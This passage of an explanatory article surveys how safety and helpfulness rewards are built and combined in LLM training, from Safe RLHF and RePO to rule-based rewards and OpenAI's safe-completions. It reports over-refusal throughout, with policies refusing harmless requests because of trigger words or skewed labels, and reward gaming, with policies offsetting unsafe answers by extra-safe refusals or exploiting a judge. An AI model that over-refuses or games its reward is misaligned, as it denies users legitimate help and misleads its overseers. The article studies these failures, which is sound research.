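This holds whatever numbers are chosen. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost has a cost of zero or more. Each comparison with a safer response pushes that cost up with a force of less than one half, because the other response's cost is lower. The label term for the same comparison pulls it down with a force of at least one half, and comparisons with unsafe responses pull it down too. The cost must therefore fall below zero, however many comparisons there are.

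A second example in Pandit and colleagues has a simpler problem. It puts the safe response where the more harmful one belongs in the Safe RLHF formula, so it reports a penalty of about 12 for scores that are correct. With the responses in the correct positions, the penalty is 0.44.

The objection does apply to a developer who counts each label once per response while keeping every comparison. The proof above also assumes that training can set each response's cost independently. A real network can't do that, because it gives similar text similar scores. It may assign a higher cost to a harmless reply about picking locks because the reply resembles harmful ones.

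Pandit and colleagues found errors of this kind. In one example, a user writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that it isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response 0.80, on the unsafe side. In a larger test, a Safe RLHF policy answered 1,000 prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 94 of the responses as safe, while the new classifier classified 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those.

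These results are hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, although the two teams used different prompts. They also don't show that rankings cause the problem, because the new classifier differs in its training data as well as its loss. Pandit and colleagues trained it on 2,500 labelled examples that deliberately included safe responses with alarming words, such as an educational mention of "ethical hacking". The Safe RLHF questions came largely from red-teaming collections, where such words usually did indicate harm. Separating the two explanations would require training both kinds of model on the same data. Until then, adding safe responses with alarming words to the training data seems more likely to help than giving up the rankings.

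### Two heads on one network

Running two large scorers takes roughly twice as much computation per response as running one. Using a single network with two small output layers, called *heads*, takes less. Both heads receive the same internal representation of the response, and each produces its own score or scores.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a network with two heads. One head learns from ordinary comparisons. The other predicts ratings that people or models gave to individual attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The training penalty is the Bradley–Terry penalty for the first head plus the squared error of the second head's predictions. The two heads can learn from different sets of responses.

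Training the heads together improved both. With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, the comparison head scored 81.1 on the safety part of RewardBench, against 66.2 for a scorer trained on comparisons alone. With 400,000 comparisons, the gain shrank to 5 points. The attribute head gained more, with its safety score rising from 54.3 to 83.6 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues also tried training two separate scorers and averaging their outputs. The average was worse than the comparison scorer alone at choosing the best of many responses, because the attribute scorer was weak.

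This is not evidence that one network should score both help and harm. The attributes all describe the quality of an answer, and the paper's mathematical argument assumes that higher attribute ratings go with being preferred. On risky requests, helpfulness and safety often conflict, and there Tanwar and Atanasova found shared neurons working against each other.

Separate heads should still ease that conflict somewhat. In a scorer with one output, a neuron that responds to refusals either raises or lowers the score. With two heads, the same neuron can raise the safety score and lower the helpfulness score.

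*Pragma-VL* (2026), a project on models that handle images as well as text, put a similar idea into practice. Its scorer first learns separate helpfulness and harmlessness heads on a shared network. Training then freezes everything learned so far and adds a final head that combines the two scores into one. A policy trained for comparison against a single-head scorer learned to give the same kind of templated refusal to harmful and legitimate requests.

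That is one comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model, but it is consistent with the case for keeping two scores, even when one network produces both. However, sharing a network may make both scores wrong on the same responses. For example, if the network learns to treat the word "kill" as a sign of danger, both heads use the same faulty representation.

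## Combining the two scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so a developer with two scorers has to choose a formula for combining their scores. The choice matters most when the most helpful response is unsafe and the safest one is useless. In the invented example used for every formula below, a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. Response A gives full instructions and a list of equipment. Response B explains in general terms how such thefts work and how owners can prevent them. Response C declines and offers nothing else.

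| Response | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s |
|---|---|---|
| A: full, unsafe answer | 5 | −2 |
| B: careful partial answer | 1 | 1 |
| C: flat refusal | −3 | 5 |

A safety score below 0 means the response is unsafe. A cost model would give the same numbers with the signs reversed, so A would have a cost of 2. Response B shows *partial compliance*, giving general information on a risky request but leaving out the details that would make it usable for harm. Most developers would want the policy to learn B.

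### A weighted sum

The simplest formula is h + w·s, where the developer picks the weight w. It gives A a total of 5 − 2w, B a total of 1 + w and C a total of −3 + 5w. A has the highest total when w is below 8/7, and C does when w is above 8/7. B never has the highest total, because it scores lower than C whenever w is above 1 and lower than A whenever w is below 4/3, and every weight meets at least one of those conditions.

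A graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other shows why. The midpoint of the line from A to C has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 1.5. B has the same helpfulness but less safety, so it lies inside that line, and a weighted sum only picks points on the outer edge. If B's safety score were 2 instead of 1, weights between 1 and 4/3 would select it. That range is still narrow, and it shifts whenever retraining changes a scorer's scale.

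The KL penalty softens the outcome only slightly. At w = 8/7, A and C each have a total reward of 2.71, and B has 2.14. With β = 0.1, training still multiplies the odds of A over B by about 300.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with linear sums. A high score on one quality can offset a very low score on the other. An improvement of a given size also counts just as much when the score is already good as when it is unacceptable, so training can go toward making a safe refusal even safer.

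Dai and colleagues compared their method, Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training, with seven fixed weights. They had GPT-4 compare each resulting policy with the starting model. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, while weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced, but those policies improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

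### A limit on average harm

That method starts from a different statement of the goal. Instead of trading help against harm at some rate, the policy should be as helpful as possible without being unsafe:

maximise the average of R(y), subject to C(y) ≤ 0 for every response y.

R is the helpfulness reward model's score and C is the cost model's. The cost model's fixed zero is useful when combining them.

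Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response, so Dai and colleagues relaxed the condition to one about the average:

average of C(y) + d ≤ 0,

where the developer can raise d to demand a lower average cost. They then used a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a constraint into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. The multiplier λ is never negative, and training looks for

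min over policies, max over λ, of −(average R) + λ · (average C + d).

In practice, training alternates between two steps. The policy first takes a step towards higher values of R − λC, scaled down by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge updates. Then λ changes according to

log λ_new = log λ_old + α · λ_old · (average C + d),

where α sets the speed and the average cost is a running estimate from recent responses. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit. Then log λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08, which makes harm slightly more expensive in the next policy step. Once the average cost drops below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

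The team trained Alpaca-7B this way over three rounds. Workers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess. Gains of that size would normally correspond to beating the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

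These results can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new comparisons, newly trained scorers and, from the second round on, harder prompts. The comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better, but it tested only seven fixed weights, with none between 1 and 2. At any moment λ is just a weight, and in theory a fixed weight equal to its final value would lead to the same policy. The practical advantage of the multiplier is that nobody has to guess that value in advance.

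### When refusals pay for unsafe answers

Since λ is a weight, the adjustable version has the same blind spot as the fixed one. In the car-theft example, λ rises while the policy favours A and falls while it favours C, so it settles near 8/7, where the two tie. A policy that gives A 5/7 of the time and C 2/7 of the time has an average safety of

5/7 · (−2) + 2/7 · 5 = 0,

which meets the limit exactly. Its average helpfulness is 19/7, or about 2.7. Giving B every time would yield only 1. So by the formula's own standard, the best policy hands out the full theft instructions in most conversations and stonewalls in the rest.

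A stricter limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dai and colleagues required an average cost of −3 or lower in their second and third rounds. In this example, that would mean an average safety of at least 3, and the best policy would still give A 2/7 of the time.

A real policy would be more likely to mix safe and unsafe responses across prompts than on the same prompt. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes even though half its output is unsafe. If the cost model gives refusals very low costs, a policy that over-refuses on some prompts can respond harmfully to others and still pass.

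Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), stops giving credit for extra safety. The policy trains to maximise

R(y) − λ · max(C(y), 0),

with the usual KL penalty. The max term equals the cost if the response is unsafe and zero if it is safe. For the three responses, the totals are 5 − 2λ for A, 1 for B and −3 for C. B wins as soon as λ exceeds 2. C can never win, because its safety score of 5 no longer earns it anything over B.

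The multiplier λ also updates differently. After each batch it grows in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), so it rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls. The developer sets a ceiling on it. The implementation splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains the policy for helpfulness alone on safe responses, and for a λ-weighted mix of helpfulness and lower cost on unsafe ones.

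Peng and colleagues first checked whether compensation happens in practice. They took a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with an average limit didn't make it safer, whereas RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared the finished policies:

| Policy | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
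|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the fifth row, very low costs on some responses compensate for unsafe responses elsewhere. The average cost is −6.92, far below zero, yet the cost model scored almost a quarter of the responses as unsafe. The Llama rows are also the fairer comparison, because Peng and colleagues trained those policies themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used the Safe RLHF model its developers had released. On Llama, the average helpfulness score fell by 1.20 under Safe RLHF and rose by 0.16 under RePO.

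The first two columns of figures come from the same cost model that guided the training, so they probably make every trained policy look better than it is. GPT-4, a more independent judge, also rated RePO much better, but it classed far more responses as unsafe overall.

RePO relies heavily on the cost model to place responses on the correct side of zero. A response with a cost of −0.1 incurs no penalty, so only its helpfulness matters, and training pushes the policy right up to the boundary. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero. When the limit applies to average cost, one such error shifts the average only slightly. But RePO doesn't penalize an unsafe response that the cost model wrongly scores below zero, and the more helpful that response is, the more strongly training reinforces it.

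### Turning "both" into a sum

Another approach still adds the two scores, but first transforms each one so that raising an already high score adds little to the total. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived such a formula in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* by asking what it would mean for a response to be both safe and helpful.

They call a response good on some quality if a judge would prefer it to a chosen *reference* response. The Bradley–Terry model already supplies the probability of that, which is sigmoid(score − reference score). If the judgements of helpfulness and safety are independent, the probability that a response is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the combined reward is

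log sigmoid(h − h_ref) + log sigmoid(s − s_ref).

Adding the transformed scores therefore acts as a logical "and". With both reference scores at 0, the example works out as follows:

| Response | Chance it is helpful enough | Chance it is safe enough | Chance of both | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.993 | 0.119 | 0.118 | −2.13 |
| B | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 | −0.63 |
| C | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.047 | −3.06 |

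B has the highest combined reward by a comfortable margin. C's safety score is four points higher than B's, but the transformation shrinks that lead to 0.31. A's safety score is three points lower than B's, and the gap is still 1.81 after the transformation. The transformed score falls by about a point for every point the original falls when the original is far below the reference, but barely changes when the original is far above it.

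The flattening also makes sense for a single score. Suppose judges prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Both are clearly good, and a learned scorer probably can't tell them apart reliably. With β at 1, training on the raw scores would multiply the odds of the second response relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed scores would raise those odds by about 1%.

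To test the formula, Wang and colleagues trained one small reward model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and another on the harmlessness half, then used both to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared the formula with a weighted sum of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best, which is a tougher comparison than a plain average. A response won if a much larger scoring model rated it above the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

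The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also won when the researchers skipped reinforcement learning and instead had the starting model write up to 191 responses, keeping the one with the highest combined reward. This result and those for policies that had barely moved are good evidence for the "and" effect, because there was little chance to exploit the scorers' mistakes in either case. Further from the starting model, the raw sum's performance got worse and the gap widened. The policies trained on transformed scores also had more balanced pairs of scores, while the others tended to do very well on one quality and badly on the other.

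In separate runs for helpfulness and harmlessness, training on transformed rather than raw scores reduced list formatting, which the helpfulness scorer rewarded, and advice to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, which the harmlessness scorer rewarded. However, the larger scorer used to evaluate the combined experiment was trained on the same dataset as the small ones, so it may share some of their biases.

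The independence assumption requires only that, for any one response, a judge's opinion of its helpfulness doesn't affect the same judge's opinion of its safety. It can hold even if helpful responses are more dangerous on average. It fails when a judge's first impression influences all their answers. If the same judges who found B helpful enough also found it safe enough, the true chance of both would be 0.73 rather than 0.53, and the formula would undervalue B.

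The references need more care, because they replace the weights in setting how much each score matters. Raising the safety reference makes the safety standard harder to meet and so makes safety more important. In the example, B keeps its lead until the safety reference reaches 4, where it ties with C. A developer might reasonably choose a canned refusal as the standard for harmlessness, as the researchers did when training on harmlessness alone. In the example, that would put the safety reference at 5, and C would beat B by −3.74 to −4.33. For the combined training, the researchers based the references on the starting model's responses to each prompt and set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile.

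The reference has to vary by prompt because a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts. A fixed reference of 0 may be far too easy to reach for some prompts and out of reach for others. On the helpfulness task, Wang and colleagues got worse results when they applied the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference than when they used raw scores. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

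Maura-Rivero and colleagues borrowed a similar curve from economics, where each extra loaf of bread adds less satisfaction than the last. In the version they tested, a safety score below 0 counts double, a safety score above 0 becomes log(s + 1), and helpfulness stays as it is. The totals are then 1 for A, 1.69 for B and −1.21 for C, so B again scores highest. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on this reward and had a language model compare it with one trained on the plain sum h + s. Leaving out ties, the new model won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. But the plain sum had a fixed weight of 1, so some of the gain on harmlessness may have come from counting harm double, which a larger weight would also have done.

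### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI took a more direct route in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes the training of GPT-5 (the next section covers the experiments). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h · s.

A response with a severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe response that helps nobody also gets almost no reward. Because the helpfulness score includes indirect help, a policy can still get a good reward by helping in another way when answering in full would reduce its reward too much. A flat refusal like C would not get that reward.

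If h and s are the two probabilities in the table above, the product ranks responses in the same order as the log-sigmoid sum. The fourth column is the product, and the last column is its logarithm. Taking a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so B comes first, A second and C third either way. This doesn't work with raw scores, because two negatives multiply to a positive. A useless, dangerous response with scores of −3 and −5 would get a reward of 15.

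Training depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their order, and the two rules give different sizes. With β at 0.1, the product multiplies the odds of B over A by about 64, while the log sum multiplies them by roughly 3.5 million.

The product and the log sum differ most among bad responses. If a fully helpful response's safety score falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the product falls by 0.009, which will barely affect training, while its logarithm falls by 2.3. The product therefore gives a policy little reward for improving from a terrible response to a merely bad one. If all its responses to a prompt score exactly 0 on safety, their rewards are identical and the policy can't learn from them. The log sum still rewards small improvements near 0, but it goes to minus infinity as a score approaches 0, so a grader that gives scores of exactly 0 would need a floor.

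The two rules also treat risk differently. Suppose one policy always scores 0.7 on both qualities, while another always scores 1 on helpfulness but scores 1 on safety half the time and 0.01 the other half. The product averages 0.49 for the steady policy and 0.505 for the risky one, so it ranks the risky policy slightly higher. The log sum reverses the order, averaging −0.71 for the steady policy and −2.30 for the risky one. This gives developers who worry about rare disasters a reason to use logarithms, but those whose safety grader sometimes gives a zero by mistake may prefer the product, because a single false zero distorts it less.

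Neither rule prevents trade-offs between safety and helpfulness in the middle of the range. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 and a fully safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5 both get a product of 0.5. If the grader gives a safety score of 0.5 for a minor violation, extra helpfulness can make up for that violation.

Taking the lower of the two scores would prevent that trade. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the minimum on harmless prompts, so that safety alone can't produce a high reward. On the raw scores in the example, the minimum is −2 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C. But a minimum compares the two scores directly, so a point of helpfulness has to mean about the same as a point of safety.

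### Choosing the scorer by prompt

All of these formulas treat every prompt alike. A developer can instead look at the prompt first and decide which score should count. Meta did this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), which had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. The reward was

- the safety score, if the prompt carried a tag marking it as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15;
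- the helpfulness score, in all other cases.

Meta then converted the result back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, partly to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

If the car-theft question carries the tag, only safety counts, so C wins even though B is more useful. Without the tag, A's raw safety score of −2 corresponds to 0.12, which is under the threshold, so A's reward is its safety score. B and C get their helpfulness scores. The raw rewards are then −2 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C, so B wins.

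That second result is fragile. The threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.73. If the safety model had rated A at −1.7, A's reward would have switched to its helpfulness score of 5, and A would have beaten every other response. A small error in one scorer near the threshold can change the reward by almost seven points. The threshold serves as a backstop for missing tags, but Meta reports that it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in its safety test set. Of the responses that fell below the threshold, 89% were unsafe.

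Several projects from 2026 also sort the prompts, mostly for models that reason before they answer. DuoAlign, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *One Model, Two Modes*, trains models that handle images and text. Any safe response to a harmful prompt, including a refusal, earns 0.6, and any unsafe one earns −1. The researchers did not grade the safe responses for helpfulness, to give the policy less opportunity to over-optimise against the judge. As a result, B and C earn the same reward on the car-theft question. On harmless prompts that look suspicious, the judge also scores helpfulness and penalises refusals. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a higher reward on harmful prompts the earlier the model's reasoning identifies the danger. On harmless prompts, it bases the reward on a 0-to-10 rating of over-refusal.

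A third system, ASCL, has simple enough rewards to show what a wrong label does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, give up to 1.5 points for safety on harmful prompts. On sensitive but harmless prompts they give 0.5 for safety and 1 for complying. Leaving aside penalties for formatting and tool use, that produces these rewards:

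| Response | Prompt labelled harmful | Prompt labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer that complies | 0 | 1 |
| Safe answer that complies | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The scheme works as intended when the labels are correct. If a harmful prompt is labelled harmless, however, an unsafe answer earns twice as much as a refusal. Labelling a harmless question harmful is a milder mistake, because a safe answer and a refusal then both earn 1.5 points, and only errors by the safety judge push the policy to refuse. Those errors do mostly favour refusing, though, as with the question about killing a Python process.

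Other designs make that second mistake worse. In *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives a high reward for refusing a harmful prompt and a penalty for complying with it. If the Python question were labeled harmful, this reward would directly train the model to refuse it.

Reinforcement learning improved both safety and helpfulness in ASCL's 8-billion-parameter model. Compared with supervised training on example answers alone, it raised the share of safety tests in which the model was safe from 97.2% to 99.0% and cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.0% to 4.3%. But the same family of safety classifiers supplied the rewards and judged the tests. The largest drop in over-refusal, from 43.8% to 5.2%, was on a test set from the same source as the harmless training prompts. The smaller drop on XSTest, from 12.4% to 5.6%, is probably more representative. ASCL also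 changed how the model consults safety rules and how training weights its responses, so the reward formula accounts for only part of the improvement.

Even with perfect labels, a policy can learn to over-refuse, because it never sees the labels and may use a crude method to tell which kind of prompt it is facing. Liu and colleagues tracked a policy during ordinary safety training and found that over-refusal kept rising between steps 40 and 100, when the reward was already close to its maximum. They attribute this to words like "exploit", which appeared often in the harmful prompts and came to trigger refusals on their own. They then identified the words that most influenced a model's refusals and had GPT-4o write harmless prompts containing them, so that refusing whenever these words appeared would lose reward. Together with a second change, which made the model less dependent on the formatting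 around a prompt, this cut over-refusal by more than 58%.

Some prompts have no correct label. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) points out that many ambiguous prompts have both a harmful and a harmless reading, such as the car-theft question, which could come from a thief, a worried owner or a novelist. OpenAI ran into this problem with o3, an earlier model that it had trained to decide between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two requests to o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, which is a good argument for scoring the response's content rather than guessing the user's intent.

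The choice between formulas then comes down to which assumption a developer can best defend.

| Rule | Choice in the example | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A or C, depending on the weight | One rate of exchange between help and harm suits every response | A high score on one quality hides a very low score on the other |
| Limit on average cost | A mixture of A and C | Harm matters only on average | Very safe refusals make room for unsafe answers |
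| Penalty on each unsafe response | B, once λ exceeds 2 | The cost model's zero is accurate for every response | Unsafe responses that land just below zero go unpunished |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | B | The references are sensible and the two judgements are independent | A badly chosen reference brings back A or C |
| Product | B | Both scores run from 0 to 1, and 0 means worthless or clearly unsafe | It barely separates bad responses from worse ones, and extra help can offset a minor violation |
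| Choice of scorer by prompt (Llama 2's version) | C with the tag, B without it | Every prompt has one correct label, and the developer knows it | A wrong label rewards the wrong behaviour |

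## Grading against written rules

All of these formulas depend on the quality of the two scores they combine. The scorers described so far learn to imitate annotators, including their mistakes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked replies to requests about self-harm. Some of them favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A developer who notices this can quickly correct the instructions, but someone still has to relabel or replace the comparisons already collected, because they contain the old preference.

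The other option is to give the rules to a language model and have it grade the responses. At first, the language model only replaced the annotators, and a reward model still learned from its labels. In newer methods, the language model applies the rules during training, and its grades go directly into the reward.

### AI labels for harm, human labels for help

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make all the comparisons for harmlessness. They gave the model 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

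The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful. It answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers using a principle, and rewrote them. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app, then replaced that answer with a warning about privacy and the law. The researchers trained a second model on the rewritten answers so that reinforcement learning would start from a less harmful policy.

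This second model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the labelling model, saw the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the label. If it gave A 80%, the reward model learned to score A higher than B by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. Rounding each label to 100% for one response gave much worse results. When the labelling model reasoned step by step first, it usually chose one option with near certainty. The researchers then had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap at about 0.4 points, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

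They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both.

The main goal was to avoid the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier policy, whose canned replies crowdworkers had rewarded. The new policy was almost never evasive and explained its objections to harmful requests, although too much training filled its replies with stock phrases. Crowdworkers also judged it less harmful than equally helpful policies trained on human harm labels.

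This result doesn't establish that AI labels are better than human ones, because the human labels dated from a period when workers judged only harm. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies. The policy trained on human labels was therefore judged by a standard that nobody had applied to its training data. A page of written principles fixed a fault in tens of thousands of labels, but people following the same principles might have done just as well.

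### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the labelling model to decide what harm is. Mu and colleagues wanted the kind of control that a detailed annotation manual gives. Their method, Rule-Based Rewards (RBR), starts from two documents. The content policy defines which requests count as unsafe in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy gives the ideal type of response to each kind of request:

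- a *hard refusal*, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, for requests such as writing malware;
- a *soft refusal*, which acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines to give methods, for requests about harming oneself;
- compliance, for harmless requests, including ones that merely touch on a dangerous subject, such as classifying a hateful text.

The researchers then broke the desired behaviour into *propositions*, statements about a response that are either true or false. "The response contains a short apology" is one. Others cover whether the response refuses, complies, or criticises the user. In the team's experience, language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. For each type of request, a set of rules turns the answers into a ranking. A simplified version looks like this:

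| Rank | Request that calls for a hard refusal | Request that calls for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses without judging the user | Complies with a complete, accurate answer |
| Less good | Refuses in judgemental language | Complies, but unhelpfully |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Doesn't comply |

During training, a grader reads each response, and the probability it gives to "yes" for a proposition becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. Further φ values give the probability that the response belongs in each rank. There are around 20 of these numbers for each type of request. The total reward is

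R_total = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_help comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

To find the weights w, the team had a model write four responses to order for each prompt. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The ranking follows from the rules, so nobody has to label it. The fit then minimises, over pairs of responses,

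max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

which is zero once the better response leads by at least a point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that for the question about killing a person the helpfulness model gives 4 points to a workable method and 1 point each to a polite refusal and a scolding one. Before any rules apply, the penalty for the pair of the method and the polite refusal is 1 + 4 − 1 = 4. Now suppose the rules add 2 points for refusing, subtract 2 for scolding and subtract 4 for forbidden content. The polite refusal then scores 3, the scolding one 1 and the method 0, and the penalty for every pair is zero.

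The weights only suit the helpfulness model they were fitted to. The rules can only subtract a fixed amount, so a more detailed method that scored 8 for helpfulness would end up with 4 and outscore the polite refusal. Refitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team also tried two sets of weights chosen by hand. In a medium-sized model, the heavier set raised the share of responses free of unsafe content from 94.5% to 98.6%, but lowered the share of harmless requests that the policy didn't refuse from 93.7% to 87.7%.

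For the main test, Mu and colleagues trained three large policies and judged the responses themselves, without knowing which policy had written which.

| Training data | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

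F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab / (a + b). It is low when either percentage is low, so a policy that refused everything would be perfectly safe but get an F1 of 0.

RBR's F1 score of 97.1 is well ahead of the 91.7 for human feedback, but the helpfulness-only policy, trained with no safety data, scored 95.8, within the margin of error of RBR. The test was small, with 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a hard refusal, and F1 gives safety and over-refusal equal weight. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, the helpfulness-only policy avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for RBR and 99.8% for the policy trained on human labels. Those figures come from RBR's own grader, but Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, put the three in the same order with smaller gaps. Someone who worries mainly about rare disasters could reasonably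 still choose human labels.

The first policy trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the scorer had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the over-refusal even though safety data made up just 1% of the scorer's training set. The team corrected the labels by adding bad refusals from a list of about 50, and the table shows the corrected version. RBR avoids this problem because it penalizes any refusal of a harmless request, whether or not the dataset includes an example of one. When the team added RBR to the over-cautious human-feedback scorer, the medium-sized policy's over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points.

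### Scoring the answer instead of the request

RBR can apply the right rules only after each request has been classified. Mu and colleagues labeled the requests automatically, and people agreed with only 85% of the labels that called for compliance. For the other 15%, the policy was trained under rules that a person wouldn't have chosen.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a way to rely less on such labels by checking whether the response itself breaks a written policy. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to ask whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting, instead of whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing. A question about how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods, roughly like response B in the earlier example. Intent still matters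 when the user states it. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a polite refusal, even if the information requested is general.

Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model reads a prompt and the policy for that subject, then chooses a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. The model being trained learns from these examples with the policy text removed, so it has to recall the rules in its own reasoning.

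The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score as the reward. The safety grader penalizes severe or definite violations of the written policy more than minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness grader gives a high score to a response that does what the user asked or serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in another way, which can include a well-reasoned refusal.

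OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same as far as possible. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times per prompt. A reasoning model then graded every response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

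The safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones. A flat refusal gets 1 on the helpfulness scale and a response that offers safety education gets 2, so a one-point gain on malicious prompts is roughly the difference between "I can't help with that" and a refusal with some useful advice.

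However, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. A model that tries to help probably has more chances to say something unsafe than one that stops after a single sentence. OpenAI suggests that the extra failures were mostly minor. It had another grader, which didn't see the written policy, rate how harmful the unsafe responses were. Those from the safe-completion model were less severe for all three kinds of prompt, and the reduction in high-severity harm was clearest on malicious ones. The shift also appears when severity is measured as a share of all responses, so the added minor failures don't fully explain it.

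The released models show larger gains. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But those two models differ in many ways besides safe-completion training. The matched pair was equally safe on the biology prompts, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point.

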